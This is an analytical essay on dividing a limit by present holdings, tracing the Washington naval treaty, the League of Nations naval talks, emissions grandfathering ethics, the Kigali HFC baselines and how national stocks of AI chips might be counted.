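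The American 38 per cent consisted mostly of unfinished ships. The United States was giving up only four dreadnoughts in service, the *Delaware*, *North Dakota*, *Michigan* and *South Carolina*, totalling 72,000 tons. The remaining 250,000 tons must have been credit for the thirteen unfinished ships on the scrap list. These would have totalled 552,800 tons when complete, so Hughes was treating them as about 45 per cent complete on average. The Navy's accounts later implied a figure of 36 per cent for eleven of them.

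France was therefore comparing finished ships with ships still under construction. If only finished dreadnoughts were counted, the United States was giving up 13.5 per cent of its tonnage, and the same cut would have left France with about 142,000 tons. Hughes also gave France no credit for the five ships of the *Normandie* class, of about 25,000 tons each, on which France had done almost no work for seven years. If he had counted them as half complete, a 38 per cent cut would have left France with about 141,000 tons. Either correction makes the rule less harsh, but still leaves France with less than the 175,000 tons it was offered.

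### Whether France's relative strength doubled

Hughes told Briand that the agreement "really doubles the relative strength of the French navy". Without it, he argued, the United States and Britain would very soon have over a million tons each, more than six times the French total. Under the treaty, each would have three times as much as France.

| What the count includes | United States, tons | France, tons | France as a share of the United States |
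|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dreadnoughts | 532,650 | 164,500 | 31% |
| The same, plus work done on unfinished American ships | about 848,000 | 164,500 | 19% |
| The same, with all fifteen American ships finished | 1,150,650 | 164,500 | 14% |
| Treaty limits | 525,000 | 175,000 | 33% |

The claim is true of the American fleet if Congress would have paid for all fifteen ships. It is weaker for Britain, whose 22 ships on the November list and four new battlecruisers came to about 776,000 tons, less than five times the French total. Britain could reach a million tons only by including old ships that were already going for scrap. France's position relative to the American dreadnoughts already at sea hardly changed.

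Still, Hughes had a good point in arguing that a freeze would protect France, which could not afford a naval race, from states that could. France did not have the money for ten battleships, and Hughes wrote to Briand that it would be "most disappointing" to learn of such spending when the United States was anxious to help France recover. For most of the 1920s, lack of money held back the French battle fleet more than the treaty limit did. The treaty let France and Italy lay down new battleships in 1927 and 1929, while the larger navies were still observing the building holiday, but France did not lay one down until the *Dunkerque* in December 1932.

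### Briand's answer

Briand replied from London on 18 December. He accepted the American figure for capital ships, which he called "attacking ships" and the most costly kind, and said he was certain his parliament would support him. But he refused corresponding reductions in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines. He wrote that France needed these for defence because it had a long coastline and many distant colonies. He told reporters in London that people seemed to forget that France was surrounded by three seas.

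Cost probably mattered as much as the difference between attack and defence. France could not afford many battleships whatever the treaty allowed, but it could afford submarines and already had a good number. The Associated Press report in the Morning Oregonian put French submarines, built and under construction, at 42,000 tons, nearly 10,000 more than France would get if its battleship ratio applied to them as well. France would therefore have had to give up submarines under the same ratio that left it room to add battleships. Albert Sarraut, who led the delegation by then, said that France would not measure its needs by any other navy's submarine fleet and would ask for its "actual and irreducible necessities". The attempt to limit the smaller ships failed because of this appeal to need.

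Italy was much easier to satisfy. It wanted equality with France at the lowest level France would accept, and it got the same 175,000 tons. The Italian government wanted to save money, so it preferred limiting the French fleet to enlarging its own.

### Brazil and the Santiago conference

France could at least bargain, because the three-power agreement depended on France. Other states learned of the rule after the treaty was signed. In September 1922 the Assembly of the League of Nations discussed extending the Washington principles to countries that had not taken part, and Brazil objected at once. Garcia's study of Brazilian diplomacy, *A diplomacia dos armamentos em Santiago* (2003), quotes a telegram in which President Epitácio Pessoa told his delegates to refuse any limit below what the defence of 1,200 leagues of coast required. He wrote that Brazil's existing navy was far below the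 country's strict needs.

Brazil had started the South American battleship race and then fallen behind. It ordered three dreadnoughts under its 1906 programme and received two in 1910, but ran short of money and sold the third to Turkey in 1913. Argentina responded with two newer and better ships, and Chile received one of its own in 1920. Armando Burlamaqui, a naval captain, gave the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies the total tonnage of the three navies.

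| Navy | Warships | Tons | Share of the three navies' tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 29 | 108,375 | 44% |
| Chile | 30 | 79,528 | 32% |
| Brazil | 17 | 59,193 | 24% |

Brazil had about 30 million people, and a freeze would have left it with the smallest of the three fleets. Burlamaqui told the deputies that a country without arms could not understand talk of disarmament.

Chile, which was to host the 1923 Pan-American conference at Santiago, proposed that the American states cut military and naval spending "in equal proportion". Equal cuts preserve the existing ranking, as Hughes's rule did. Brazil's foreign minister, Félix Pacheco, said his government could accept this only if the proportions took account of territory, population, coastline and the current capacity to mobilise. He added that Brazil was only now starting to organise its army and navy, while others had worked on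 theirs without a break.

Hughes chaired the preparatory meetings in Washington. A year earlier he had refused to discuss national needs with Britain and Japan, but now he called a change of wording indispensable and replaced "equal proportion" with "a just and practicable basis". Brazil agreed because the new phrase was vague enough to keep its options open. Hughes had much less at stake in South America, where no fleet threatened the United States, and a formula that committed nobody was enough to get the subject onto the agenda.

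In April the Chilean government proposed limiting capital-ship tonnage and restricting warship purchases for five years, as the Grey River Argus' *Naval Armaments* (1923) reported. Such a pause would have come when Brazil's navy was near its weakest. The conference closed in early May without an agreement, and the Waikato Times' *Limiting Armaments* (1923) called the result a complete failure. The armaments commission's final report recommended little more than the Washington rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on poison gas. According to Garcia, Brazil ended the conference almost isolated, with a reputation for militarism.

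Argentina was an obstacle as well as Brazil. Time's *Pan-American Conference* attributed the approaching breakdown to Argentina's hostility. Argentina had the largest fleet and stood to gain most from a freeze, so naval weakness cannot explain its hostility. Time later reported that the South American republics had begun to arm after the conference, concentrating on their navies.

### The Rome meeting of 1924

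The League tried again at a meeting of naval experts in Rome from 14 to 25 February 1924. It invited states that owned capital ships but had not signed the Washington treaty, including Soviet Russia, which was not a League member (League of Nations, 1924). Each delegate gave the tonnage he considered compatible with his country's security, whereas Hughes had started from existing naval strength.

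The experts met in private. The best account of the figures is *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924), by a London correspondent of the Auckland Star who drew on newspaper reports.

| State | Reported position or request | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Its present 60,000 tons | Accepted |
| Norway | An increase | 16,000 tons |
| Denmark | An increase | 18,000 tons |
| Netherlands | An increase | 26,000 tons |
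| Greece | Equality with Turkey | Accepted |
| Spain | 105,000 tons | 80,000 tons |
| Argentina, Brazil and Chile | Not reported | 80,000 tons each |
| Soviet Russia | 490,000 tons | No allotment |

These numbers are not entirely reliable. The correspondent wrote that Argentina had no official representative, but the League's list includes an Argentine captain. Hawera & Normanby Star's *Naval Conference* (1924) carried a Reuters report that put the Spanish allotment at 83,000 tons and the Russian claim at 400,000. But the reports agree that the experts had stopped using present fleets as the basis. Brazil's allotment of 80,000 tons equalled those of Argentina and Chile, and was a third more than the total displacement of its navy by Burlamaqui's count. Burlamaqui and Pacheco had wanted something like this, and Brazil could now have accepted a limit without ranking third among the three countries.

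The Soviet delegate, Evgeny Berens, argued that Russia faced four seas and needed a fleet in each, or it would be inferior to Sweden in the Baltic. He also wanted the Baltic and the Dardanelles closed to all warships. Time quoted him as saying that a limit was "all right" for the United States, England and Japan. The Evening Post's *The World's Navies* (1924) reported that the Admiralty counted six Russian battleships that month. Even at a generous 25,000 tons each, they totalled 150,000 tons, less than a third of the larger figure. The Soviet government had said in December 1922 that its navy had shrunk by 75 per cent since 1917, so Berens was in effect asking for much of the old fleet back.

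The meeting ended with an official declaration of unanimity, although the Spanish delegate had published a statement saying he had withdrawn over his country's tonnage. The League's Council decided that the differences were too fundamental for a full conference. In its journal, the League of Nations Union (1924), a British society that supported the League, wrote that the Washington principle "finds small favour with most States". It also thought that basing limits on need would lead to endless argument.

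### Absence or weakness

Briand explained the failure at Rome differently. In February 1927, as foreign minister, he declined an American invitation to new naval talks among the five Washington powers. In his note, which the American ambassador forwarded to Washington (Herrick, in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*), he recalled that the states absent from the Washington conference had refused to adopt principles established there. He argued that they would be no readier to accept new principles decided without them.

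The date of the count explains the French and Swedish positions better than resentment at exclusion does, though resentment surely played a part. France had a seat at Washington and still asked for more than twice the tonnage of its dreadnoughts, while Sweden had no seat and accepted its present tonnage. France had lost seven years of battleship building to the war, Brazil had run out of money halfway through its programme, and Russia had been through revolution and civil war. For each of them, the fleet of the early 1920s was a poor guide to what it had been able to build before or might build later. A limit in proportion to that fleet would restrict them more than it would restrict a state near its normal strength, so they had more reason to refuse it.

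The smaller northern states fit this less well. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands had stayed out of the war but still wanted more tonnage than they had. They lost nothing by asking for it, and none of them had to show that it would build the ships. Some of the demands at Rome were probably high simply because the committee had invited every navy to name its own limit.

An earlier baseline would have put other states at a disadvantage. In 1922 the League of Nations' Assembly suggested that European states cut their military spending to the level of 1913, at pre-war prices. The commission that studied the idea objected, in its *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), that some states' spending in 1913 had matched their security needs far more closely than others' had. Europe had also changed profoundly since then, and a year of preparation for war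 was a strange standard for disarmament. The Council put off a decision. For battleships, a 1913 baseline would have helped Russia, but it would also have restored Germany to second place in the world, which France would never have accepted.

### Germany's 35 per cent

Germany had the lowest baseline of all, imposed by its enemies. The Treaty of Versailles left it six old battleships, limited their replacements to 10,000 tons each and banned submarines. In May 1924 the British government told the Commons that German naval disarmament was "practically complete" (Hansard (1924)). Allocating tonnage by existing strength would have made that weakness permanent, and no German government regarded it as a fair measure of the country's standing.

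By 1935 Germany was rearming openly, and Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. On 18 June, in an exchange of notes with Hitler's government, Britain agreed to a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, which Germany had the right to raise to equality. Germany then had two modern armoured ships of a nominal 10,000 tons each and a few pre-dreadnought battleships, so the 35 per cent referred to a fleet it meant to build.

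Germany's 35 per cent share of Britain's treaty allowance of 525,000 tons of capital ships was 183,750 tons, which was 8,750 more than France's allowance. Perhaps by coincidence, 35 per cent is also 1.75 to 5, the ratio newspapers quoted for France in December 1921, when the planned American and British ceilings were still 500,000 tons. France had accepted its limit under pressure from Hughes, on the argument that it could get nothing better. Germany waited until it could build, and Britain then offered it a larger share than France's without consulting France.

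The British government preferred a limit Germany had agreed to over a stricter one it was already ignoring. This was reasonable, since nobody was prepared to enforce Versailles at sea, but the agreement restrained Germany very little. Germany was starting from almost nothing and needed years to reach 35 per cent, so its yards could work at full capacity without breaking the limit. When Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, the German battle fleet was still well below the limit.

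## Arguments for and against dividing a limit by present holdings

France, Brazil and Soviet Russia objected to limits proportional to the fleets they happened to have in the early 1920s. Most of the theory about such limits comes from a later dispute over how to divide a fixed total of greenhouse gas emissions. Governments have relied heavily on past emissions when setting national targets, but most philosophers who have considered the practice think it unjust.

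*What is grandfathering?* (Knight 2012) gives the basic rule that each party may emit the same percentage of the total as before. If a state holds *h* units of a world total of *H*, and the parties agree on a cap of *C*, its quota is *C* × *h*/*H*. The philosopher Simon Caney, whose definition Knight quotes, adds that the parties receive their quotas free of charge. An alternative is to make the parties buy their quotas at auction.

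Under what Knight calls strong grandfathering, only past use counts. Under moderate grandfathering, past use always gives a party some claim, but other considerations can outweigh it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change was moderate. It required most rich countries to cut emissions to 92 per cent of their 1990 level, but allowed Australia 108 per cent and Iceland 110, and it set no limits for poor countries. Hughes's plan was also moderate, since it started from existing fleets but gave Britain and the United States equal ceilings.

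### One cap divided five ways

Suppose three states, Alder, Birch and Cedar, hold 100 units of something dangerous between them and agree to a combined cap of 60. An independent panel finds that they need 30, 15 and 30 units respectively. These needs total 75, so dividing the cap by need means cutting each figure by a fifth.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units held today | 60 | 30 | 10 |
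| Population, millions | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Quota by present holdings | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Quota by equal shares for each state | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Quota by population | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Quota by need | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| One ceiling of 25 for all | 25 | 25 | 10, free to rise to 25 |

Dividing the limit by present holdings instead of population triples Alder's quota and cuts Cedar's to a fifth. Birch has 30 per cent of both the units and the people, so its quota is 18 either way.

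Unlike the other rules, the common ceiling that Japan asked for in 1934 does not divide a total. With a ceiling of 25, Alder and Birch come down to 25, Cedar stays at 10, and the three hold 60 units. If Cedar later builds up to the ceiling, they hold 75. Only a ceiling of 20 would guarantee that the total stays within the cap of 60, and that is the same as equal shares.

In climate politics, "equal shares" usually means equal shares per person, so the limit is divided by population. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) notes that some supporters of this view would let past high emitters keep larger shares at first and move towards equality over time. Halfway through such a transition, Alder would have 24 units, Birch 18 and Cedar 18.

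### The case for present holdings

The first argument for the rule is that it requires no agreement about what anyone deserves. Alder and Cedar may disagree completely about whose needs are more urgent, but both can see that Alder has 60 units. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because people can count holdings in different ways. In 1921, the American General Board's counts of Japanese strength ranged from 53 to 97 per cent of American strength. Grandfathering replaces a dispute about merit with one about counting, which is narrower and usually easier to settle.

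Grandfathering also requires the smallest cut from the party best able to refuse. Alder gives up 24 units if the states divide the cap by present holdings, 36 if by need, 40 if equally and 48 if by population. If the treaty is worthless without Alder, the rule that takes the least from Alder has the best chance of producing a treaty. The law professor Eric Posner takes a similar view in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, where he argues that a treaty is feasible only if it makes every state better off "by its own lights" than it would be with no treaty.

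Posner's test compares a state's position under the treaty with the position it would have had without one. For a latecomer, that can be very different from its present position, so the test does not necessarily support grandfathering. If Cedar expects to grow to 30 units, a quota of 6 makes it worse off unless the cap brings it some large benefit or the others pay it to join. Brazil refused a freeze in 1923 for roughly this reason. Katō Tomosaburō accepted one because he thought Japan would lose the naval race that would otherwise follow.

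The argument from power also gives a latecomer no reason to think its quota is fair. Knight compares a high emitter's threat to stay out of a treaty to a demand for protection money. It may be right to pay, but that does not justify the demand. Caney adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*, that even if a treaty produces enough benefit for everyone to gain, a powerful state may hold out for so much that others carry more than their fair share of the burden. A government that signs because it has no alternative may well reopen the question when it becomes stronger, as Japan did.

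### Bovens's argument from property

The remaining argument is that people who invested in good faith deserve some protection. Bovens (2011) develops it from John Locke's seventeenth-century theory of property in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*. Locke thought people could come to own unclaimed land by working it, as long as they left "enough and as good" for others and wasted nothing.

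Bovens treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases as a similar commons. The first steam engines used a little of it and harmed nobody, because plenty remained. Countries came to use different amounts as their industries grew. Once the spare capacity ran out, any further expansion did harm. Bovens argues that if people had noticed in time, they would have stopped the expansion and let existing users keep what they had, just as they would have respected existing farms once the free land was gone.

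Bovens imagines a lake where fishers have bought boats of various sizes and noticed too late that the stocks are collapsing. He thinks few people would respond by giving everyone in the neighbourhood, fisher or not, an equal right to the catch. Most would at least partly respect what the fishers had invested while there were enough fish. He notes that the European Union considers how much each national economy depends on fishing when it sets quotas, and does not equalise the catch per head.

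The claim covers only the use that countries had built up before the capacity ran out. Bovens considers later increases illegitimate, even where nobody knew of the harm, and thinks rich countries owe something for them. He does not know when the capacity ran out, but supposes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. But if it ran out early, rich countries have no Lockean claim to most of what they emit.

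Bovens limits his conclusion. He writes that if Americans had emitted a hundred times as much per head as Indians when the commons closed, fixing that ratio for ever would be "bordering on moral madness". He contrasts this with a lake where the authorities stop issuing boat licences. Newcomers there miss a hobby, and they can try another lake or buy someone else's licence. A country without emission rights stays poor and so cannot raise the money to buy them.

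Bovens supports this distinction with an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a drought dries up every well but one. Nozick thought the owner could not charge whatever he liked if his well had survived by luck, but perhaps could if it had survived because he looked after it. Bovens adds that the credit for good management fades as the well passes to the owner's heirs. He therefore favours quotas that start unequal and steadily converge, with rich countries helping to pay for the transition.

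The property argument applies poorly to battleships. Locke allows people to take something only if this leaves others no worse off, but a new warship makes other states less safe from the day it enters service. The 1916 American programme alarmed Britain and Japan before any of its ships were finished. A government could truthfully say that it had spent its taxpayers' money lawfully, but this is a much weaker claim than Bovens's farmers have.

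### Knight's argument from reliance

Knight rejects the argument from property. He objects that people born after the commons has closed never had the chance to make a first claim, and that they deserve neither credit nor blame for what they inherit. He also doesn't think emitting carbon could earn anyone a right to emit more. But he thinks past emissions can matter because people come to depend on them.

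Knight asks who would benefit most from each unit if everyone started with none. Suppose two equally well-off people, one emitting 6 tonnes and the other 3, have only 5 tonnes to share. After each has received 2, one tonne remains. Without it, the high emitter has to cut by two-thirds and the low emitter by one-third. The high emitter probably needs it more, so Knight would give the high emitter 3 tonnes and the low emitter 2. With 7 tonnes, he would give them 4 and 3, since the low emitter can carry on exactly as before with 3.

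Strict grandfathering would give the high emitter two-thirds of either total. Knight's reasoning would give it 60 per cent of the smaller total and 57 per cent of the larger, closer to an equal split. He explains that high emitters can usually make their first cuts cheaply. He also puts basic needs ahead of past use, so his argument applies mainly among countries that are already comfortable. It would give Americans, who emitted 18 tonnes of carbon dioxide each in 2008, somewhat more than the French, who emitted 5.9, but far less than three times as much.

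Reliance on present holdings works differently for weapons than for fuel. If Cedar has to give up fuel, it is colder whatever Alder does. If three navies each give up 40 per cent of their battleships, none loses ground to the others and all save money. Proportional cuts are therefore easier to defend for fleets than for emissions, provided the weaker navy was reasonably safe to begin with. Katō Kanji objected that Japan would not be safe at a ratio of 60 per cent, and cutting every fleet by the same proportion would leave that ratio unchanged.

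### Luck, blame and permanence

The most direct objection is that present holdings may result from luck or past wrongs. Knight points out that if emissions quotas are based on a single year, a cold country might have an unusually warm winter that year, emit little, and then receive a quota too small for normal winters. He prefers an average over people's lifetimes. Averaging over a few years would correct for the warm winter, but would hardly have helped France, whose battleship building had stopped for seven years.

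Grandfathering also gives the largest quotas to those who did most to cause the problem. Knight answers by citing the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who observed that it can be defensible to continue something it was "indefensible to have embarked on". Someone who has built a life around a long drive to work suffers if the petrol suddenly runs out, even if they should have lived closer. Knight denies that the extra allowance is a reward, since it only keeps the high emitter as well off as everyone else. This argument is fair for people who cannot easily change their ways, but less convincing for a government that went on expanding after it knew of the harm.

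Critics also object that the rule turns a temporary lead into a right. Hayward, in *Climate Change and Ethics*, reports the concern that it would stop poorer countries from dealing with energy poverty and keep them underdeveloped. In the invented figures, Cedar needs 30 units and gets 6. Bovens and Knight can reply that they would not keep such a quota in place. Knight's justification no longer applies once grandfathering stops making people better off, and Bovens wants the quotas to converge. But a transition only works if the states with the larger quotas give them up on schedule. Hughes's treaty had no such schedule, and by 1930 some American senators were treating Japan's 60 per cent as a matter of principle.

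These arguments don't show that the rival rules are right. Caney, one of the firmest critics of grandfathering, also rejects equal emission rights. He argues that people have unequal needs, since some live in colder places or depend on medical equipment. He also doubts that emissions are the right thing to divide. If two people live equally well, one on coal power and the other on solar, the second has no complaint about emitting less. A fair division should consider everything people have, and dividing one good in isolation ignores most of it.

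American officers made a similar complaint in 1921, that equal battle fleets ignored Britain's bases and merchant ships. However, governments can rarely negotiate about everything at once. They can sometimes make up for a narrow treaty with a side bargain, as when Japan accepted its ratio in return for limits on fortifications.

E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* says philosophers have overwhelmingly rejected defenses of grandfathering. It reports growing interest in a related idea, that people may have a claim when a rule change upsets expectations they had good reason to hold. On that view, the date of an investment matters a great deal, because nobody can reasonably rely on a rule they know is about to change.

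### How the baseline date changes what states build

If a state's quota depends on its holdings at a certain date, the state has a reason to increase them before then. Suppose Cedar adds 10 units before the count. Total holdings rise to 110, and Cedar's quota rises from 6 to 10.9. Alder's quota falls by 3.3 units and Birch's by 1.6, although their holdings haven't changed.

If Alder adds the 10 units instead, its quota rises only from 36 to 38.2, because it already holds most of the total. A latecomer that can afford to build therefore gains more from each unit it adds. If all three states expand by half, their quotas stay the same, but together they have to give up 90 units to reach the cap instead of 40.

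A state that cuts early loses out in the same way. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of legal, economic and political research, finds that the practice removes the incentive to reduce before regulation begins. Britain stopped building capital ships in 1918, so three years later it had almost none under construction to count under the completion rule. The review also finds that in some cases no other mechanism may be possible.

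Setting the baseline in the past removes the incentive to build, since no government can change what it held last year. A surprise date does much the same, which was one benefit of Hughes's secrecy. But a surprise is hard to arrange when everyone knows talks are coming, and Japan still had time to hurry the *Mutsu* into commission. Announcing a future date is worst, because every government then knows how long it has left to build.

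If the baseline is a past date, each party will argue for the year that suits it, as the League of Nations found when it considered going back to 1913. An old baseline also gives no credit for investments made in good faith after it, which weakens one of the main arguments for grandfathering. A recent date protects those investors best, but the best way to prevent a rush to increase holdings is to choose a date before anybody was thinking about a treaty.

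Governments might ease this conflict by giving notice early. In *Prospective Grandfathering*, Serkin and Vandenbergh use the example of natural gas to ask whether lawmakers who foresee a legal change can act early enough to weaken later claims. A government could announce, years before it agrees to any cap, that new installations will earn no quota. Investors could then hardly say that the cap surprised them. The announcement would have to be believable, though, since investors who expect the government to relent will build anyway.

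### The Montreal Protocol and its later baselines

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries a later baseline than rich ones. For the main CFCs, rich countries measured their cuts against 1986, and developing countries against their average for 1995 to 1997. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties extended the treaty to HFCs, refrigerants that had replaced many of the older chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases.

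The Kigali Amendment divides developing countries into two groups. Group 2 includes India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, and Group 1 includes China and most of the rest. *Kigali Amendment*, by the European industry body EFCTC, gives the baseline formulas. A 2026 briefing by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, lists the final cuts.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
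|---|---|---|---|
| Years averaged for HFC use | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Final cut from baseline | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

HCFCs are an older family of refrigerants that the Protocol was already phasing out. A country that still relied on them in its baseline years would have used few HFCs, so a limit based only on its HFC use would have been too small for the equipment it was about to replace. Suppose a country used 20 units of HFCs a year and had an HCFC baseline of 40. It would get a baseline of 46 if it were a developing country, more than twice its actual HFC use, and 26 if it were a developed one. The formula was negotiable even among developed countries. Five former Soviet states, including Russia, were allowed to add 25 per cent of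 their HCFC baseline instead of 15, and had a gentler start to their reductions.

The developed countries could not raise their baseline because it was already in the past when they agreed to it, but the developing countries had at least three years' notice of theirs. If a Group 1 country uses 30 extra units in one baseline year, its three-year average rises by 10, and so does its annual limit from 2024. This increase falls to 9 units with the 10 per cent cut in 2029, to 7 in 2035 and to 5 in 2040. By the end of 2044, the 30 extra units have raised the country's total allowance by 164.

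The Kigali Amendment sets each country's limit from its own record instead of dividing a fixed total. A country that inflates its baseline therefore raises the total without reducing anyone else's limit, so other governments have less reason to object than Alder and Birch would.

CEEW, an Indian research institute, has warned that "inflated baselines", late ratification and a shortage of HFC data threaten the amendment's aims. Producers had a strong incentive to pad their baselines, but how far they acted on it is uncertain, because HFC use would probably have grown in the baseline years anyway as developing countries bought more air conditioners and switched from HCFCs to HFCs. To separate this growth from padding, an investigator would have to estimate what each country would have used without the treaty. The official figures are the countries' own reports, and in 2026 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat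 was still waiting for baseline data from six countries that had recently ratified.

Even with some padding, Kigali treats latecomers better than the Washington treaty did. Latecomers get a count closer to their normal level of use and more time to adjust, and the final cuts are so deep that the original shares matter less and less. The rich countries gave up little by agreeing to this, because Indian refrigerants do not threaten any one of them. Hughes could not have offered Japan another eight years of battleship building before the count, since the United States would have had to keep building too.

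## What would count as an existing stock of AI chips

Negotiators dividing a cap on AI chips by present holdings would have to decide when a chip starts to count, how to compare different models, and which state or firm to credit with each chip. The last question hardly arose with battleships, because each navy owned, crewed and berthed its own. Most public figures on chip stocks come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company accounts, customs records and satellite images.

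### From order to working chip

A cloud company orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia. The designer often delivers them to a firm that assembles servers, which sends them on to a data centre, where the operator installs them. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the designer delivers them and records the sale. Installation can take weeks or months after the hardware arrives. The totals therefore include chips awaiting installation, but not Nvidia's unsold stock.

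The gap between delivered and working chips is wide because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Even if deliveries had been steady all year, chips delivered in the last three months would have made up a sixth of the year-end stock, and many of them may not have been running yet.

Chips on order are further from being a stock. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that companies were ordering more chips than factories could supply. Some orders also need a government's permission. IFP, another Washington policy institute, estimates that one American export rule could let up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia's H200s, go to China. That would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in a year. If orders counted towards a quota,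 the United States could shrink China's quota by refusing export licences.

Long-term computing contracts are the closest modern equivalent of the battlecruisers that Britain had ordered but not started in 1921. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so presumably much of this money will pay for hardware that Google, Amazon and other cloud companies buy. A negotiator who counted both Anthropic's contracts and the cloud companies' orders would count many chips twice.

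A half-built data centre is easier to count than a half-built battleship, because the finished part already works. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. It is 57 per cent complete by computing power, but 48 per cent complete by electrical capacity (170 of 351 megawatts) or cost ($6.4 billion of $13.3 billion). Negotiators could avoid choosing between these figures by counting only the 81,000 already there, which was not possible under the naval completion rule.

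### The reference chip

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. If a state holds *n* chips that each perform *r* trillion such operations a second, its stock is *n* × *r*/1,979 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

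Like a battleship's tonnage, this number is easy to look up but leaves out a lot. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends on arithmetic speed. When a model is answering users, the chip's memory often matters more.

Nvidia's H20 shows how much the choice of measure can change a count. Nvidia designed the chip for the Chinese market, with arithmetic speed low enough to stay within American limits and unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from April 2026, puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

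According to Epoch's count, reported in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Chinese companies had 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5.5 per cent. If each H20 counted as one H100 and every other chip kept its present weight, the Chinese share would double to about 11 per cent.

Measuring chips by memory would also change the comparison between chip makers. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would be about 9 per cent of Nvidia's measured by memory, but only 1 per cent measured by computing power.

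Networking matters too, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's H800, another chip for the Chinese market, had slower links than the H100 but counts as a full H100-equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an American rule that did take networking into account, an executive order of October 2023, since revoked. It made cloud providers report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations a second and network links above 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. A double threshold can identify the sites that matter, but it cannot be used to add up a national stock, because it does not set how much bandwidth equals a given amount of speed.

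Epoch has tried to build a broader unit, an index published in November 2026 that measures how well chips run models, based on memory and communication between chips as well as speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times. Negotiators would probably still choose arithmetic speed, since manufacturers publish it and nobody has to agree on how to weight the components. But China would have good reason to object, because it has many H20s.

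### Place, owner and user

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, as cloud providers usually do, they would count toward Malaysia's stock by location, America's by ownership and China's by use.

| How chips are assigned | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location, from customs records | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to 2026 |
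| By owner, without smuggled chips | at least 71% | just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| By use, including chips rented abroad | no estimate | about 14% | Early 2026 |

The figures by location, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, date from October 2026 and include chips that China makes itself. In the row for owners, the American figure covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI found that their share had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024. The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

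Counting chips by who uses them gives the least certain figure. ChinaTalk estimates that China can draw on 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 are made in China, 460,000 legally imported, 450,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad. The rental figure comes from a simulation with wide input ranges, because none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

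Location is probably the best basis for a quota between states, because inspectors can visit a building and the government there can cut off its power or seize it in a crisis. But location alone is not enough. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, point out that neither a firm's headquarters nor the place where it operates establishes government control. A state that had reached its limit could also rent chips elsewhere.

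Counting chips by location would credit the United Arab Emirates with all those installed there, including any that American companies owned and used. That total could become large. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and American permission to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each were as powerful as Nvidia's B200, which equals about 2.5 H100s, one year's imports would provide more computing power than all the chips Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

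For quotas between firms, it matters even more whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but its AI laboratory used only about a third of them. OpenAI probably used more chips than any other developer but owned almost none.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
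|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
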